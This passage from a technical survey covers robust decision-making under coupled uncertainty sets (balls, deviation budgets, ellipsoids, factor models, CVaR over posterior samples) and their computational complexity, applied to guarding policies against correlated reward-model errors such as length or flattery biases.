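The best policy's guarantee is therefore also no higher over the hull.

The same construction explains why the ordinary worst-case recursion returns the hull's value when applied to a coupled set. In Gadot and colleagues' proof, the update at state $s$ uses only the rewards available at $s$, which are the same for $\mathcal{R}$ and $C(\mathcal{R})$. The two sets therefore define the same operation $T$, so applying it repeatedly converges to the same value.

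The hull's pessimism can also lead to a worse policy. In Grand-Clément's example with two one-step states and one unknown number $t$ between 0 and 1, the agent can choose between $1-t$ and −1 in the first state, and between $2t-1$ and 0 in the second. With separate worst cases, the action paying $2t-1$ looks as bad as −1, so the robust policy always takes 0 there and guarantees an average of 0. But $2t-1$ is high exactly when $1-t$ is low, so the action is a good hedge. If the two states are equally frequent, taking it half the time gives an average of

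$$\tfrac12\Big[(1-t)+\tfrac12(2t-1)\Big]=\tfrac14,$$

whatever $t$ is. A rectangular set rules out hedges like this, because the adversary can use one value of $t$ in the first state and another in the second.

The comparison is only between a set and its own hull. If an analyst sizes a coupled set and a rectangular set separately, either can be more pessimistic. The danger of missing a shared error arises when the analyst assumes errors are independent and shrinks the set accordingly.

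### A ball over the whole reward vector

Gadot and colleagues study a coupled set with a single limit on the size of the entire list of errors,

$$\|e\|_p=\Big(\sum_{s,a}|e(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\alpha .$$

Hölder's inequality states that $d\cdot e\le\|d\|_q\,\|e\|_p$ when $1/p+1/q=1$. The adversary can reach this limit, so the robust return is

$$d\cdot\hat r-\alpha\,\|d\|_q .$$

The worst reward function in the set has a simple formula:

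$$r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{d(s,a)}{\|d\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

For $p=2$, the Euclidean norm, the adversary lowers each reward in proportion to how often the policy collects it. For $p=1$, it spends the whole error budget on the most visited state-action pair, or splits it among several that tie. As $p$ grows, the adversary spreads the error more evenly. At $p=\infty$, each reward can vary independently within an interval of the same width, so the ball is rectangular. For finite $p$, the ball is coupled because a large error in one reward leaves less room for error in the others.

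The penalty $\alpha\|d\|_q$ is smallest when the policy spreads its visits evenly, so Gadot and colleagues call the method frequency regularization. They also prove that, for any closed, bounded and convex set of rewards, some stationary policy achieves the best worst-case return, and that this return is the same whether the policy is fixed before or after the adversary picks the reward.

An experiment compared the ball with an s-rectangular set on small random problems with five actions and 5, 10 or 15 states. The test rewards came from a normal distribution centred on the nominal rewards, with correlated errors that neither training method took as input. The s-rectangular policy guarded against an error of length up to $\alpha$ in each state, and the ball policy guarded against an error of length up to $\alpha$ across all states together. Each policy was scored by the average of its worst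 5 percent of returns over 1,000 sampled reward functions. The ball gave better results on this measure, and its results depended less on the choice of $\alpha$.

This shows that separate worst cases can be wasteful even when errors are correlated. But part of the difference at any given $\alpha$ comes from the sizes of the two sets rather than their shapes. With 15 states, the s-rectangular set allows a total error of length up to $\sqrt{15}\,\alpha$, 3.9 times as much as the ball. The experiment also did not vary how much of the error was shared.

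Gadot and colleagues then tested the penalty on two simulated control tasks, driving a car out of a valley and making a four-legged robot walk. Each task had a zone where the agent lost reward, and the zone's size changed between training and testing. When the change was large, their method did better than both a standard algorithm and training on many randomly altered rewards. Resizing the zone alters the reward in many states at once, so this is some evidence that the penalty can help with reward changes shared across states, although it comes from only two tasks.

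### A budget of deviating situations

Another coupled set limits how many situations can have errors. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) lets each state's parameters vary within their own set but allows at most $D$ states to depart from their nominal values. Setting $D=0$ removes all uncertainty, and $D$ equal to the number of states recovers the rectangular set. When only rewards are uncertain, the adversary ranks the states by the loss it could cause in each, weighted by occupancy, and alters the rewards in the top $D$. In the running example, allowing ten errors of size 3 gives a penalty of $10\times 3/100=0.3$ and a guaranteed gain of 0.2.

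When a budget limits how many rewards can fall, diversifying can improve the guarantee. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2024) gives an example with two actions that each lead to a reward of 1, where at most one of the rewards can fall to 0. Tossing a coin between the actions guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, but it would guarantee nothing if both rewards could fall together.

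Mannor and colleagues justify the budget by assuming that states deviate independently. If state $s$ deviates with probability $p_s$, and $L=\log(1/\delta)$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number of deviating states is at most

$$\sum_s p_s+\frac{L}{3}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\sum_s p_s}{L}}\right).$$

For 1,000 situations that each fail with probability 5 percent, and $\delta=0.01$, this limit is 73. If the correlation between failures is 0.01, 73 is only one standard deviation above the expected 50. If failures are fully correlated, there is a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 situations fail, which is almost 14 times the limit. Under the theorem, the chance of exceeding the limit should be at most 1 percent.

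The budget on deviations suits causes of error that affect one situation at a time, such as occasional corrupted records in the training data, but is a poor fit for a bias toward flattery, because a reward model that overrates flattery does so wherever flattery appears. The developer could count the bias as one deviation instead of one per situation, but that would define a different set, made up of biases.

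Mannor and colleagues also describe an adaptive version for multi-step problems. It limits the number of steps at which parameters can deviate, and the decision maker sees each deviation after it happens and can respond. Their examples are a helicopter that meets a storm and an investor who sees a market crash.

The survey *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes a generalization of the budget called k-rectangular sets. A set is k-rectangular if what has happened in the states visited so far can leave at most $k$ different sets of possibilities for any group of other states. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, because the past never restricts what can happen in other states. A budget of $D$ deviations has $k=D+1$, because the past affects only the number of deviations left, which can be anything from 0 to $D$.

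Grand-Clément points out that a decision maker can use such a set only by observing which parameters actually occurred. This is a serious obstacle for reward errors. A decision maker can observe a storm, but a system trained on a reward model receives only the score and cannot detect when it is wrong, so it cannot count the errors so far. The standard definition also assumes a fixed number of steps and no repeated states, and some sets are k-rectangular only for a very large $k$.

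### An ellipsoid shaped by the covariance

Neither the ball nor the budget contains any information about which errors move together. An ellipsoid can include it, through the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{e:\ e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e\le\kappa^2\}.$$

The penalty follows from writing $d\cdot e$ as $(\Sigma^{1/2}d)\cdot(\Sigma^{-1/2}e)$. The second vector has length at most $\kappa$, so the product is at most $\kappa\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma d}$. The adversary reaches this limit with the errors $e=\kappa\,\Sigma d/\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma d}$. These errors are largest where the reward model's error covaries most with the error in the policy's total return, which need not be where the policy goes most often.

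With $\kappa=1.645$ and jointly normal errors, the guaranteed return of a policy fixed in advance is exactly the 5th percentile of its return. When the errors are independent and have equal variance, the ellipsoid is a ball with $p=2$. Gadot and colleagues extend their method to weighted norms, which stretch the ball along the axes to allow for errors of different sizes but cannot tilt it towards a direction in which many errors rise together.

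The table applies four sets to the policy that always takes the risky action, with a true correlation of 0.3 between errors.

| Errors the set allows | Worst errors for this policy | Guaranteed gain | Chance that the true gain is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals of ±1.645 | 1.645 in every situation | −1.14 | 0.15 percent |
| Ball with $p=2$, sized for independence | 0.16 in every situation | 0.34 | 38 percent |
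| At most ten errors of up to 3 | 3 in ten situations, 0 in the rest | 0.20 | 29 percent |
| Ellipsoid with $\rho=0.3$ | 0.91 in every situation | −0.41 | 5 percent |

The ball and the budget are both coupled sets, and the policy often falls short of the gain guaranteed under each. If the reward model is off by 3 in all 100 situations at once, the policy loses 2.5 instead of gaining the 0.2 guaranteed under the budget. A coupled set is safe only if the combinations of errors it rules out are implausible.

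A ball is the wrong shape for correlated errors. It suits independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, because their spread is the same in every direction. With $\rho=0.3$, the standard deviation is 5.5 in the direction in which all 100 errors rise equally, and 0.84 in every direction at right angles to it. The ball's radius is 1.645 in every direction, so it covers less than one standard deviation in the direction of greatest spread, which is exactly where the always-risky policy points.

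Enlarging the ball to a radius of 9.1 gives the correct −0.41 for this policy, but makes the penalty too large for policies that depend on few situations. For a policy that takes the risky action in only one situation, the penalty is 0.091, when 0.016 would be enough. Spreading a policy over more situations also reduces the penalty, because it lowers $\|d\|_2$, even though it does not reduce the risk from an error that all the situations share.

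The ellipsoid's guarantee depends on an accurate $\Sigma$. If the true correlation is 1 and the developer uses 0.3, the true gain falls below −0.41 in 18 percent of cases instead of 5 percent. Estimating $\Sigma$ from disagreement within an ensemble misses the errors that all members share, so the ellipsoid tends to be too short in the direction that matters most. A developer with an audit of many prompt families has a reasonable basis for $\Sigma$ and should prefer the ellipsoid to the ball. If the developer knows only the spread of each score, they should use intervals, even though these are pessimistic.

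### Factor models

A developer who knows what causes the shared errors can build the set from the causes. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, do this for uncertain transition probabilities. They write the probabilities for each state and action as a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors:

$$P(\cdot|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i .$$

In medicine, for example, the same genetic traits may affect how a patient moves between many states of health. The adversary can choose each factor $w_i$ independently from its own set, but each choice affects every state that uses that factor. If two states depend only on the same factor $w$, their transition probabilities must be equal, whereas the rectangular hull would let them differ.

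Goyal and Grand-Clement compared this model with an s-rectangular set on the problems of when to repair a machine and how much of a drug to prescribe. They scaled the return of the ordinary optimal policy to 100. The table gives that policy's worst return when each transition probability (or each entry of a factor) could be off by up to a stated amount.

| Maximum deviation | Machine, factor set | Machine, s-rectangular | Drug, factor set | Drug, s-rectangular |
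|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.4 | 91.7 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| 0.07 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| 0.09 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 35.6 | 31.5 |

They conclude that the factor set is less conservative. They also found that its robust policies did better on average on randomly perturbed problems. With a maximum deviation of 0.09 and unrestricted perturbations, the averages were 97.6 against 95.8 for the machine and 73.8 against 64.9 for the drug.

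However, these figures are weak evidence that coupling reduces pessimism. Grand-Clément later proved that a set of this kind has the same worst case as its (s,a)-rectangular hull when rewards do not depend on the next state, as they do not in either problem. The adversary does the most damage by making each factor lead to the least valuable states, and this choice is worst in every state at once, so having to use the same factors everywhere does not limit the damage. The gaps in the table must therefore come from how the two sets were sized, since the s-rectangular set does not contain the factor set and so cannot be its hull. When each policy is optimized against its own set, the comparison on the drug problem reverses. At a deviation of 0.09, the factor set's robust policy has a worst return of 36.6, and the s-rectangular set's has 38.7.

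The idea carries over to rewards, where coupling can make a real difference. Suppose the error is $e(x,y)=\sum_k b_k f_k(x,y)$, where the $f_k$ are features such as length or flattery, and each unknown bias $b_k$ lies between $-\beta_k$ and $\beta_k$. The penalty for a change of policy is then

$$\sum_k\beta_k\,\big|\text{change in the average of } f_k\big| .$$

A new policy might write 100 words more than the reference policy on half the prompts and 100 fewer on the other half. If the length bias is at most 0.5 per hundred words, the factor set gives a penalty of 0, because the policy's gains from the bias on one half of the prompts cancel its losses on the other. The rectangular hull gives a penalty of 0.5, because it includes the case where the reward model overrates length on the prompts where the policy writes more and underrates it on the rest.

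Suppose the share of flattering responses rises from 20 to 60 percent on every prompt, with a limit of 1.645 on the bias. Both sets give a penalty of 0.66. The rectangular worst case is exact whenever training exploits a bias in the same direction everywhere. The rectangular hull is more pessimistic only when a shared error would help the policy on some prompts and hurt it on others.

A list of biases is easy to inspect, and a developer can take the limit on each bias from an audit's regression, widened to allow for sampling error. The developer can also add the penalty of a small ball to allow for scattered errors. A set built from the list doesn't guard against a feature that nobody listed, because the penalty on that feature is zero however much training increases it.

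### Reward functions drawn from a posterior

A developer can define the set by listing $N$ complete reward functions that are all plausible given the evidence, rather than by a formula, and then guard against the worst of them. Such a list can include shared errors without an explicit covariance matrix.

Inverse reward design, introduced by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, produces a set of candidate reward functions from one that a human designer wrote. The designer had certain environments in mind, so the written reward is good evidence of what the designer wants only in those environments. The method gives a high posterior probability to any reward function under which the written reward would have led to good behaviour there. If those environments contained no lava, the posterior includes some reward functions in which lava is harmless and others in which it is disastrous.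 A system that plans for the worst function sampled from this posterior goes around lava.

The drawback of guarding against the worst sample is that the guarantee depends on how many samples the developer draws. In the running example with $\rho=0.3$, the worst gain averages −0.53 among 20 sampled reward functions and −1.30 among 1,000, even though the underlying uncertainty is the same.

Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik (2020) instead use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of cases, in their Bayesian method for robust imitation learning. The method balances CVaR against the average return over all the samples. In the running example with $\lambda=0.05$, CVaR approaches −0.64 as the number of samples grows. This is lower than the 5th percentile of −0.41 because CVaR averages the returns below that percentile.

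CVaR is itself a worst case over a coupled set. A general formula in Grand-Clément's notes, applied to $N$ equally likely samples $r_1,\dots,r_N$, gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\lambda=\min_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,(d\cdot r_i),\qquad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\lambda N},\quad \sum_i w_i=1 .$$

The adversary can shift weight towards the bad samples but cannot give any sample more than $1/\lambda$ times its original weight. With $\lambda=1$ the weights stay equal and CVaR is the plain average. With $\lambda=1/N$ the adversary can put all the weight on the worst sample.

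A list of sampled reward functions also doesn't guard against some errors. The worst case over $N$ reward functions equals the worst case over all their mixtures, which vary in at most $N-1$ directions. With 20 samples and 100 situations, probability can move between situations in many ways without changing any of the 20 estimated returns. An optimiser can make these shifts without lowering its worst-case return, even if the posterior is very uncertain about their effect. Adding more samples doesn't protect against a bias that they all share.

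### A larger radius for an optimized policy

The figure of 1.645 standard deviations is correct for a policy chosen before anyone sees the reward model's scores. But training selects policies for their high scores, so it also selects for errors that raise those scores.

Suppose the risky action's true gain is 0 in all 100 situations and the errors are independent, so each score is pure error. A policy that takes the risky action wherever the score is positive will take it in about 50 situations and have a predicted average gain of 0.40. The penalty for a fixed policy that takes the risky action in 50 situations is $1.645\times\sqrt{50}/100$, or 0.12. The developer would therefore report a guaranteed gain of 0.28 with 95 percent confidence, when the true gain is 0. The guarantee fails almost every time, even though the developer has the right covariance matrix.

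To cover any policy that training might choose, the radius must be large enough for the most favourable one. The same inequality that gave the ellipsoid's penalty shows that

$$\max_{d}\ \frac{d\cdot e}{\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma\, d}}=\sqrt{e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e},$$

if $d$ may be any vector. For $n$ jointly normal errors, the square of the right-hand side has a chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. With $n=100$, its 95th percentile gives a radius of 11.15. The penalty on the selective policy becomes 0.79 and the guarantee −0.39, which is correct but very cautious. With $\rho=0.3$, the same radius would guarantee the always-risky policy a gain of only −5.7.

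A developer can use a smaller radius by limiting which policies it chooses among. A radius of 2.58 is enough to cover ten candidate policies at once, and covering 1,000 takes 3.89. If the errors that matter come from five biases, so that policies differ in risk only through five average features, a radius of 3.33 covers every possible policy. With a factor model like this, the radius depends on the number of biases and not on the number of prompts, which is a strong practical argument for using one.

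If $\hat r$ is a correct posterior mean and $\Sigma$ the posterior covariance, the remaining error has the same distribution whichever policy the developer computes from the data, so a radius of 1.645 is enough even after optimization. But a reward model trained in the usual way is a best fit rather than a posterior mean, so its developer cannot rely on this argument.

The developer can also return to the smaller radius by finishing training first and then collecting new trusted labels on the final policy's responses. Because training is already over, errors in these labels cannot have influenced the policy. If the developer uses the new labels to choose between several trained policies, the choice again depends on label errors and requires a larger radius, although the increase is far smaller for ten candidates than for all possible policies.

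## Computing the worst case and the policy that does best in it

After choosing an uncertainty set, a developer has to calculate the worst return of a given policy over the set, which is the number stated in a guarantee, and find the robust policy, which requires a search over all policies. Papers on robust decision-making often warn that these calculations are NP-hard unless the set is rectangular. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, for which decades of effort have produced none. Most researchers therefore expect any exact method to take impractically long on some large cases.

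The warning applies mainly to uncertain transition probabilities. When the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, both calculations are usually manageable, even for coupled sets.

### Known transitions and uncertain rewards

The return of a fixed policy is $d\cdot r$, so finding its worst case means minimising a linear function over $\mathcal{R}$, whether or not $\mathcal{R}$ is rectangular. Computing $d$ requires solving one system of linear equations. If linear inequalities define $\mathcal{R}$, the minimisation is a linear program, which standard software can solve even with very many variables.

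The search over policies is also simplified because memory never improves the guarantee when $\mathcal{R}$ is closed and bounded. Grand-Clément shows that for any policy with memory, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, and so the same worst case. The search therefore covers only the polytope $\mathcal{D}$ of possible occupancy measures.

If $\mathcal{R}$ is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, the decision maker gains nothing in the worst case by seeing the reward function before choosing a policy:

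$$\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} d\cdot r=\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}} d\cdot r .$$

This is a standard property of expressions that are linear in each of two variables. If the set isn't convex, seeing the reward function before choosing a policy can help a lot. In the example with one state and two actions, the rewards are either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. A decision maker who knows which pair is true gets 1 per step, while one who doesn't can guarantee only 1/2.

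### The linear program

Suppose the set is a list of $N$ reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_N$, and let $p_0(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$. The robust policy comes from the following program, whose variables are the guarantee $t$ and the occupancies $d(s,a)$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & t\\
\text{subject to}\quad & t\le\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_i(s,a) && \text{for } i=1,\dots,N,\\
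& \sum_a d(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a) && \text{for every state } s',\\
& d(s,a)\ge 0 && \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first group of constraints keeps $t$ at or below the return under every listed reward function. The second is a balance condition: the discounted visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted transitions into it. The balance condition and the last line are together satisfied by exactly the occupancy measures that some policy can produce.

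In the one-state example, let $\gamma=0.9$. The balance condition is $d_1+d_2=1+0.9(d_1+d_2)$, so $d_1+d_2=10$. The two reward functions give the constraints $t\le d_1$ and $t\le d_2$, so the largest possible $t$ is 5, reached at $d_1=d_2=5$. The corresponding policy takes each action with probability 1/2.

The solution also gives each reward function a weight, and these weights define the mixture of the listed functions that leaves the decision maker worst off. Here each weight is 1/2. Either action has a reward of 1/2 under this mixture, so every policy scores 5, including the policy that always takes the first action and guarantees nothing. A developer who trained a policy only on the worst mixture could therefore end up with no protection.

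Alternating between the adversary and the policy has a similar problem. If the developer repeatedly finds the worst reward function for the current policy and then fully optimises the policy for it, the policy switches back and forth between the two actions. Each of these policies guarantees 0, and only their average guarantees 5. In a problem with several steps, the developer should average the occupancy measures, for example by picking one of the policies at random at the start of each episode and following it throughout.

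The program can have several solutions. All of them reach the highest possible minimum, but some do worse than another policy under some reward functions and no better under the rest. Grand-Clément proves that at least one solution avoids this. To find such a solution, the developer can fix $t$ at its best value and solve again for the highest total return across the listed reward functions.

Other sets need only small changes. If $\mathcal{R}$ consists of all $r$ with $Ar\ge b$, for a known matrix $A$ and vector $b$, linear programming duality turns the adversary's minimum into a maximum:

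$$\min_{Ar\ge b} d\cdot r=\max\{\,b\cdot y:\ A^\top y=d,\ y\ge 0\,\}.$$

The developer can then maximise over $d$ and $y$ together in a single linear program. A set built from $K$ biases, such as length and flattery, adds $K$ variables and $2K$ constraints, however many prompts there are. Conditional value at risk (the average over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of $N$ sampled reward functions) also fits, because it equals

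$$\max_t\Big[\,t-\frac{1}{\lambda N}\sum_{i=1}^N\max(0,\ t-d\cdot r_i)\Big].$$

The ellipsoid's penalty is convex in $d$, so it leads to a standard convex program, as does the frequency penalty that Gadot and colleagues derived for a ball.

For problems too large to solve all at once, the developer can improve the policy in small steps. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that repeatedly finds the worst case for the current policy and improves the policy slightly for that case. With known transitions, the method approaches the robust policy if every state has some chance of being the starting state. The paper's bound on the number of steps contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ for $\gamma=0.9$, so the bound shows that the method converges but doesn't give a useful estimate of how long it takes.

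### Different starting points and observed rewards

In an ordinary decision problem, one policy is best from every starting state. This also holds for closed, bounded and convex rectangular sets, but it can fail for coupled ones. In the earlier example with two one-step states, the reward in the first is $1-t$, and an action in the second hedges against it by earning $2t-1$. When the two states are equally likely, taking the hedge half the time guarantees 1/4. If the agent always starts in the second state, there is nothing to hedge, so the best policy never takes that action and guarantees 0, while taking it half the time would guarantee only −1/2.

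A coupled guarantee therefore holds only for the mix of prompts the developer used to compute it. A policy robust across all of a company's traffic may rely on errors in coding questions offsetting errors in medical ones, and a hospital that sends only medical questions gets no such offset.

The result about memory also depends on the agent not seeing its rewards. Grand-Clément's policies with memory record only states and actions. If the agent in the one-state example could see its rewards, it would choose its first action by coin toss, learn from the reward which action is better, and take that action from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$, this guarantees an expected return of $0.5+0.9/0.1=9.5$ instead of 5.

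If the set of reward functions is convex, observing the rewards doesn't raise the guarantee. If the set in the example also includes every mixture of the two reward functions, it includes one that gives both actions a reward of 1/2. Under that function every policy earns 5, whatever it observes. Observation can still improve the outcome when the true reward function is milder than the worst case.

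In practice, an observation of the true reward is a trusted label. Labels raise the guarantee most when the developer has a few sharply different hypotheses, such as "the raters rewarded flattery" and "they did not", that a modest number of labels can tell apart.

### Spreading risk over two options

Diversification can improve the worst case under coupled sets, but not under separate intervals. In the example of 100 situations, suppose there are two risky actions, A and B, each with a predicted gain of 0.5 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. For each action, the errors in any two situations have a correlation of 0.3, but the errors on A are unrelated to those on B. This might happen if the reward model's possible bias on A concerned length and its possible bias on B concerned confident wording.

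Let the developer score a policy by its predicted gain minus one standard deviation, which is its worst case over an ellipsoid with $\kappa=1$. If the policy takes A in a fraction $x$ of the situations and B in the rest, the variance of its average error is

$$0.3\,\big[x^2+(1-x)^2\big]+\frac{0.7}{100}.$$

Taking A in every situation, or B in every situation, gives a standard deviation of 0.554 and a score of −0.05. Taking each in half the situations lowers the standard deviation to 0.396 and raises the score to about +0.10. If only one risky action is available, the developer should choose the safe action, which scores 0, but if both are available, the robust policy takes a risky action in every situation. Choosing between A and B by coin toss in each situation scores slightly higher, at 0.11, because it spreads the scattered errors over 200 scores instead of 100.

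Separate intervals of one standard deviation give each of these policies a score of −0.5. Mixing A with B therefore doesn't improve the score, and an optimiser that uses these intervals will choose the safe action.

If A and B share a bias, so that every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the half-and-half policy scores −0.05 again. The benefit also depends on how cautious the developer is. With caution set at 1.645 standard deviations, the half-and-half policy scores −0.15 and the safe action scores higher. A policy would then have to mix at least four unrelated options to score above 0. Even then, mixing protects only the average. If the reward model badly overrates long answers, giving other users something else doesn't help the users who receive the long ones.

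### Reward problems that remain hard

Even when the transitions are known, the problem can be NP-hard if policies must be deterministic, meaning that they always take the same action in a given state. Wu and colleagues prove this for a problem with only two steps and a budget that allows only one reward to fall.

In this construction, chance sends the agent to one of $3n$ states with fixed, unequal probabilities. In each state, the agent picks one of $n$ endings. Each ending gives a reward of 1, but the adversary can reduce one of these rewards to 0 and will choose the ending that the agent reaches most often. No policy can guarantee more than $1-1/n$, and achieving that requires the agent to reach all the endings equally often. A deterministic policy assigns each state to one ending, so to achieve this guarantee it must divide the $3n$ state probabilities into $n$ groups with equal sums.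 Deciding whether that is possible is NP-hard. A randomised policy avoids this problem by choosing each ending with probability $1/n$ in every state.

For two-step problems of this kind, Wu and colleagues give a fast algorithm that achieves nearly a fifth of the best deterministic guarantee. For longer problems with larger budgets, they prove that no fast algorithm can achieve any fixed fraction of it unless P = NP. Language models usually sample their replies, so they can use randomized policies instead. A developer who sets a model to always give its most probable reply loses this option.

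Optimising Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion is NP-hard for general reward distributions, even when policies can randomise. The difficulty comes from choosing which reward functions to ignore. To maximise the return that at least 95 of 100 sampled reward functions reach, a developer has to choose five to ignore, and each of the about 75 million possible choices gives a different linear program. Maximising conditional value at risk over the same sample takes one linear program. The result is never above the 5th percentile, so the developer can report it as a conservative percentile guarantee.

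### Why uncertain transitions are harder

Transition probabilities multiply along a path. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after getting past two states, and it gets past the first with probability $t$ and the second with probability $1-t$, for the same unknown $t$. The return is proportional to $t(1-t)$, which is 0 at $t=0$ and $t=1$ and positive in between. An adversary minimizing the return therefore sets $t$ to 0 or 1. If linear constraints connect many such numbers, the adversary has to find a combination of zeros and ones that satisfies them all, which is an NP-hard integer programming problem.

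Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that computing the worst case over a general coupled set of transitions is NP-hard, even for a single fixed policy. Their proof reduces integer programming to this problem by turning each constraint of the integer program into a linear constraint on the uncertainty set, as Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The proof doesn't carry over to uncertain rewards with known transitions, because the return is then linear in the unknown rewards.

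The uncertainty sets that make the worst case hard to compute are also the natural ones to use. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) note that the sets that make the best use of limited data are often not rectangular. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives the example of a joint confidence region, where a single quadratic constraint links all the transition probabilities.

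Memory can also help when the transition model is uncertain. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent has two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, and two transition models are possible. Under the first model, the first action ends the task with a return of 1, and the second leaves the agent where it is. Under the second model, the second action ends the task with a return of 4, and the first leaves the agent where it is. The best stationary policy takes the first action with probability 0.87 and guarantees a return of 0.93. A policy that takes the first action once and then switches to the second earns 1 under the first model and 2 under the second, so it guarantees 1. An agent that is still in the same state after one step has learned which model is true. Memory didn't help when the transitions were known because the agent learns nothing about the rewards from the states it visits.

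Improving the policy step by step can also fail. Kitamura and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and two transition models, where the aim is to keep cost low. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and always taking the first has a cost of 0.1, but any small shift from the second action towards the first raises the worst-case cost. A shift in either of the two ordinary states lowers the cost a little under one model and raises it at least nine times as much under the other. A method that takes small steps therefore stays close to the bad policy. The example refutes the claim, made in two earlier papers, one of them led by Kitamura, that such methods find a near-optimal policy for any closed and bounded set of transition models.

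Kitamura and colleagues then prove that no other fast method can fill the gap in general. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. They build a decision problem with one transition model per clause. Under each model, the agent goes to that model's clause, picks one of its three variables, and declares the variable true or false. If the declaration fails to satisfy the clause, the agent receives a penalty of 1 at every later step. A stationary policy makes the same declaration about a variable whichever clause led to it, so it can avoid the penalty under every model only if a single assignment satisfies all the clauses. With $\gamma=0.9$ and total penalties between 0 and 10, even finding a policy guaranteed to be within 3.6 of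 the best would determine whether such an assignment exists.

The construction relies on the agent forgetting the clause, because an agent that remembered it could declare whatever suited that clause. But Grand-Clément reports that finding the best policy with memory is also NP-hard in general, even with only two transition models.

### When rewards and transitions are both uncertain

A second theorem from Kitamura and colleagues is more worrying for anyone with a list of candidate reward functions. It shows that the problem is NP-hard when the cost function could be any of a finite list and the transitions are also uncertain, even if that uncertainty is (s,a)-rectangular. If the transitions were known, the same list would lead to a linear program, and if the costs were known, the recursion would handle the uncertain transitions.

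The proof reuses the clauses. Each cost function gives one clause the highest cost, so the worst transitions under that function lead to that clause. By choosing a cost function, the adversary in effect chooses one of the transition models from the first construction. With $\gamma=0.9$, finding a stationary policy within 0.36 of the best is already NP-hard.

Computing the worst case can be NP-hard even with a single uncertain state, if the reward depends on where the agent goes next. Grand-Clément proves this with a construction found with the help of ChatGPT. The construction uses a network of people, some of whom know each other. From the starting state, the agent moves to person $j$ with probability $x_j$, and the reward for arriving there is minus the total probability of the people whom $j$ knows. The return is then $-\sum_{i,j} x_i A_{ij} x_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ know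 each other and 0 otherwise. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the minimum return over all probabilities is $-1+1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else. Finding $\omega$ is NP-hard, so computing the worst case of this one-step problem is NP-hard too.

The worst-case recursion gives the exact answer when the reward doesn't depend on the next state and the joint set of rewards and transitions is closed, bounded, convex and s-rectangular.

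### Which transition problems are tractable

Rectangular sets are the main tractable case, though solving them exactly can still be difficult. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) studies sets defined by linear inequalities. For (s,a)-rectangular sets of this kind, the worst case of a given stationary policy can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the best policy also takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. If the discount factor can be arbitrarily close to 1, a polynomial-time method for finding the best policy would also solve parity games, a class of two-player games from program verification for which no polynomial-time method is known.

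Extending the recursion to coupled sets has limited benefit. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) works out exactly when the recursion is correct. At each update, the recursion solves a separate minimisation for every state, and the result is the true worst case only if one member of the set solves all these minimisations at once. If rewards can depend on the next state, only rectangular sets have this property in every problem. If rewards cannot, some coupled sets have it too, but each of them, like the factor sets of Goyal and Grand-Clement, gives every stationary policy the same worst case as some rectangular set, so coupling makes the guarantee no less pessimistic.

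Other methods can still solve some coupled problems. With known transitions, the linear program gives the exact answer for coupled reward sets that the recursion gets wrong. When the transitions are uncertain, *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar et al., 2025) gives the first polynomial-time method for evaluating a policy over a coupled set. That set places one limit on the sum of absolute deviations from the nominal transition probabilities. A single limit cannot encode the many constraints of an integer program, so the hardness proof doesn't apply.

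The method uses the fact that such a ball is a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total error budget among the state-action pairs. The adversary looks for the most damaging division. In the *Dual Formulation* preprint, Kumar and colleagues find the resulting loss by binary search. For the Euclidean norm, each step of the search contains a further problem that they solve only approximately, although in their experiments the results were close to those of a general-purpose optimiser.

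These results cover evaluating a given policy. The preprint also claims a method for finding the best policy, but the method's guarantee relies on one of the papers that Kitamura and colleagues refuted. A ball is also a poor description of shared errors, as it is for rewards, so the coupled set that is easiest to compute with may not be the one a developer needs.

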